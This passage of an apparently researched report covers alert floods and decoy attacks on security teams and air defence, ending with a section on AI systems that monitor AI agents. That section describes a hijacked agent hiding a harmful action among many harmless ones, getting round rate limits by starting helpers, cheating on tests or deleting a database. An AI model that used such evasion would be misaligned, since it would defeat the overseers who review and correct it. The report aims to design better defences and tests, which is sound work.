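*SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar tool for security centres. The tool assembles recorded traffic into a complete attack, changes the addresses to match the organisation's network, and replays the result to the sensors at a time the analysts don't know. It then compares the analysts' reports with the planted attack.

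In one experiment, 124 students worked in 63 groups for 50 minutes. About half the groups used the detector's standard set of rules. The rest used the same set minus 2,753 rules (14%) that reported things the university allowed, such as chat software. One planted attack imitated the Mirai botnet and set off several urgent alarms, while the other exploited a flaw in a mail server and set off only one.

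The smaller set of rules made no significant difference to how many groups found the noisy attack, but it roughly tripled the odds of finding the quiet one and made the odds of finding both about eight times as high. This is some of the most direct evidence that irrelevant alarms cause people to miss attacks, and it suggests that attacks with few alarms are the most likely to be missed. However, the participants were students rather than working analysts, and they knew that at least one attack was coming.

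Each planted attack is in effect a decoy that the team sends to itself. If a team reads 200 alarms a day, ten planted ones would take up 5% of its time. If 1% of its alarms are normally real, the planted ones would also raise the share worth escalating to about 6%. A bigger risk is that analysts will dismiss a real attack as a test. In Illinois, hired testers set off about 2.7 million alarms, and an intruder who behaved like them could easily hide among that many. The organisers should reveal a test only after the team has responded, and should not give planted attacks a mark that an intruder could copy.

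### Deciding in advance what to do when overloaded

Even a well-designed system will sometimes receive more than it can handle. A team can call in more people, but Tedesco and Aickelin point out that its capacity grows at best in proportion to its size, while an attacker can multiply alarms with little effort. It's better to decide beforehand what to leave for later, what to block until a person has looked at it, and who may authorise a response, because people make such decisions badly in the middle of an attack.

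Deferring work is the mildest option, and alert throttling and Huang and Zhu's RADAMS both do it automatically. If the deferred alerts are never reviewed, an attacker only has to look unimportant during the flood to escape scrutiny.

Whether to block an unread request depends on the possible harm and the cost of delay. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious and would do $1 million of damage. Letting an unread request through then costs $100 on average, so blocking it is cheaper if the delay costs $5. If the damage could be at most $10,000, the expected cost is only $1, and it's cheaper to let the request through. But attackers who cause an overload do it to slip something in, so the share of malicious requests is likely to be higher than usual during an overload, and a rule based on the usual share will be too lenient.

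If a defence blocks by default, an attacker can stop a hospital from working without breaking into its systems, by triggering enough false alarms to make the defence shut those systems down. Teams can reduce the damage by blocking only the most dangerous actions and setting a deadline for somebody to review each block.

For weapons, the most important decision is who may fire. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale to describe how much a computer does by itself. At level five, the computer acts only if the operator approves, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. At level six, it acts unless the operator stops it within a limited time, as in Patriot's automatic mode. Sheridan calls switching between these levels "trading control", and the main questions are when to hand control to the computer and when to take it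 back.

A plan for overload should state when the system may fire automatically and when control returns to the operator. For example, it might allow automatic fire when several ballistic missiles are approaching and end it as soon as the raid is over. The plan must cover combinations of settings as well as each setting alone, because the combination of automatic mode and launchers coming off standby led to the loss of the F/A-18 in Iraq. Crews also need practice at taking back control, because people who only supervise a machine tend to lose track of the situation and forget how to do the job themselves.

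Most of the evidence for planning ahead comes from accidents in which nobody had planned, which is a good reason to have a plan but doesn't show which plan works best. An enemy who learns the plan may send just enough decoys to trigger automatic fire while friendly aircraft are nearby. Keeping the trigger secret would help, as would requiring evidence that is hard to fake, such as a ballistic missile's speed, before firing automatically.

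### Tests under a flood

The usual measures of a detector do little to predict how a defence will cope with a flood of decoys. In the worked example of a team that reads 200 alarms a day, decoys left the detector's hit rate unchanged but caused the team to find about 70% fewer real attacks.

In a better test, the testers would fix the number of alarms people can read, plant a set of attacks, and count how many the team misses. They would then repeat the test with different numbers of decoys. The testers should know the detection rules and their exceptions, as a capable attacker might, and try to make the decoys rank above the planted attacks.

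Researchers have carried out parts of such a test, but apparently not all of them together.

| Test | Deliberate flood | Attacks to find | People reading the alarms | Limit on reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tedesco and Aickelin | Yes | No attack with several stages | No | No |
| Tong and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Up to 1,000 alarms per half-hour |
| Rosso and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, students | 50 minutes |

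Rosso and colleagues' method would be the easiest to extend, because it already includes people and planted attacks. The testers would only have to add a flood to the recorded traffic. They could also run the test on a copy of the network, as SAIBERSOC allows, so that the exercise doesn't hide a real intruder.

Such tests are expensive because they need many planted attacks. If a team finds 18 of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Publishing the results would help buyers compare systems, but it would also show attackers how large a flood they need. The US government keeps the results of its airport tests secret, which protects the system but prevents outsiders from judging it.

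A team that trains for one kind of flood may do well only against that kind. Testers therefore need to change the decoys each time, for the same reason airports need varied test images.

### AI monitors of AI agents

Many organisations now use an AI system to monitor AI agents and pass suspicious actions to a person. A monitored agent could itself create the distraction. For example, if hidden instructions in a web page hijacked it, it could hide a harmful action among hundreds of odd but harmless ones. Researchers do not seem to have published a test of a monitor against an agent that deliberately does this, so most of what follows is inferred from other fields.

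An operator can usually pause an AI agent when the queue of unread actions is full, whereas an air-defence crew can't pause an incoming missile. This makes blocking by default safer and less disruptive than it would be in air defence, at least for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending money. However, some users already switch on automatic approval to avoid interruptions, and they may switch off a monitor that pauses agents too often.

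Limits on each source may also work better here than on the open internet, because the operator issues the agents' identities. The limit should cover the whole task, including any helpers an agent starts. Otherwise, an agent could get around it, as scientists can with arXiv's cap.

If people read a random 1% of an agent's actions, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 300 harmful actions, but only a 1% chance of seeing a harmful action that happens once. Random checks therefore work for catching repeated misbehaviour, such as an agent regularly cheating on its tests. An action that could cause a disaster the first time it happens has to be blocked before it runs.

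Rules that wait for an attack to succeed are less suitable for monitoring AI agents, because an agent can delete a database in a second, whereas a security centre may have hours to respond to a successful break-in. Detecting the harmful act itself is still a sound principle, since a monitor that checks what a command would do should be harder to distract than one that searches for suspicious words.

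The same information would help the people who approve requests, since they often can't tell what a command will do. Requests could apply the TADMUS idea by listing the files the command would change and anything that doesn't fit the user's instructions. Standing permissions could also have expiry dates, though expiry dates are as untested for agents as for detection rules.

Planted threats have the best direct evidence. Anthropic's tests with disguised dangerous commands have measured how well people and an automatic classifier supervise its programming agent. But nobody has shown that planting such commands regularly would improve supervision. The benefit Becker and colleagues found came from changing what people expected to see. People who read a monitor's reports might benefit in the same way, but there is little reason to assume the monitor would.
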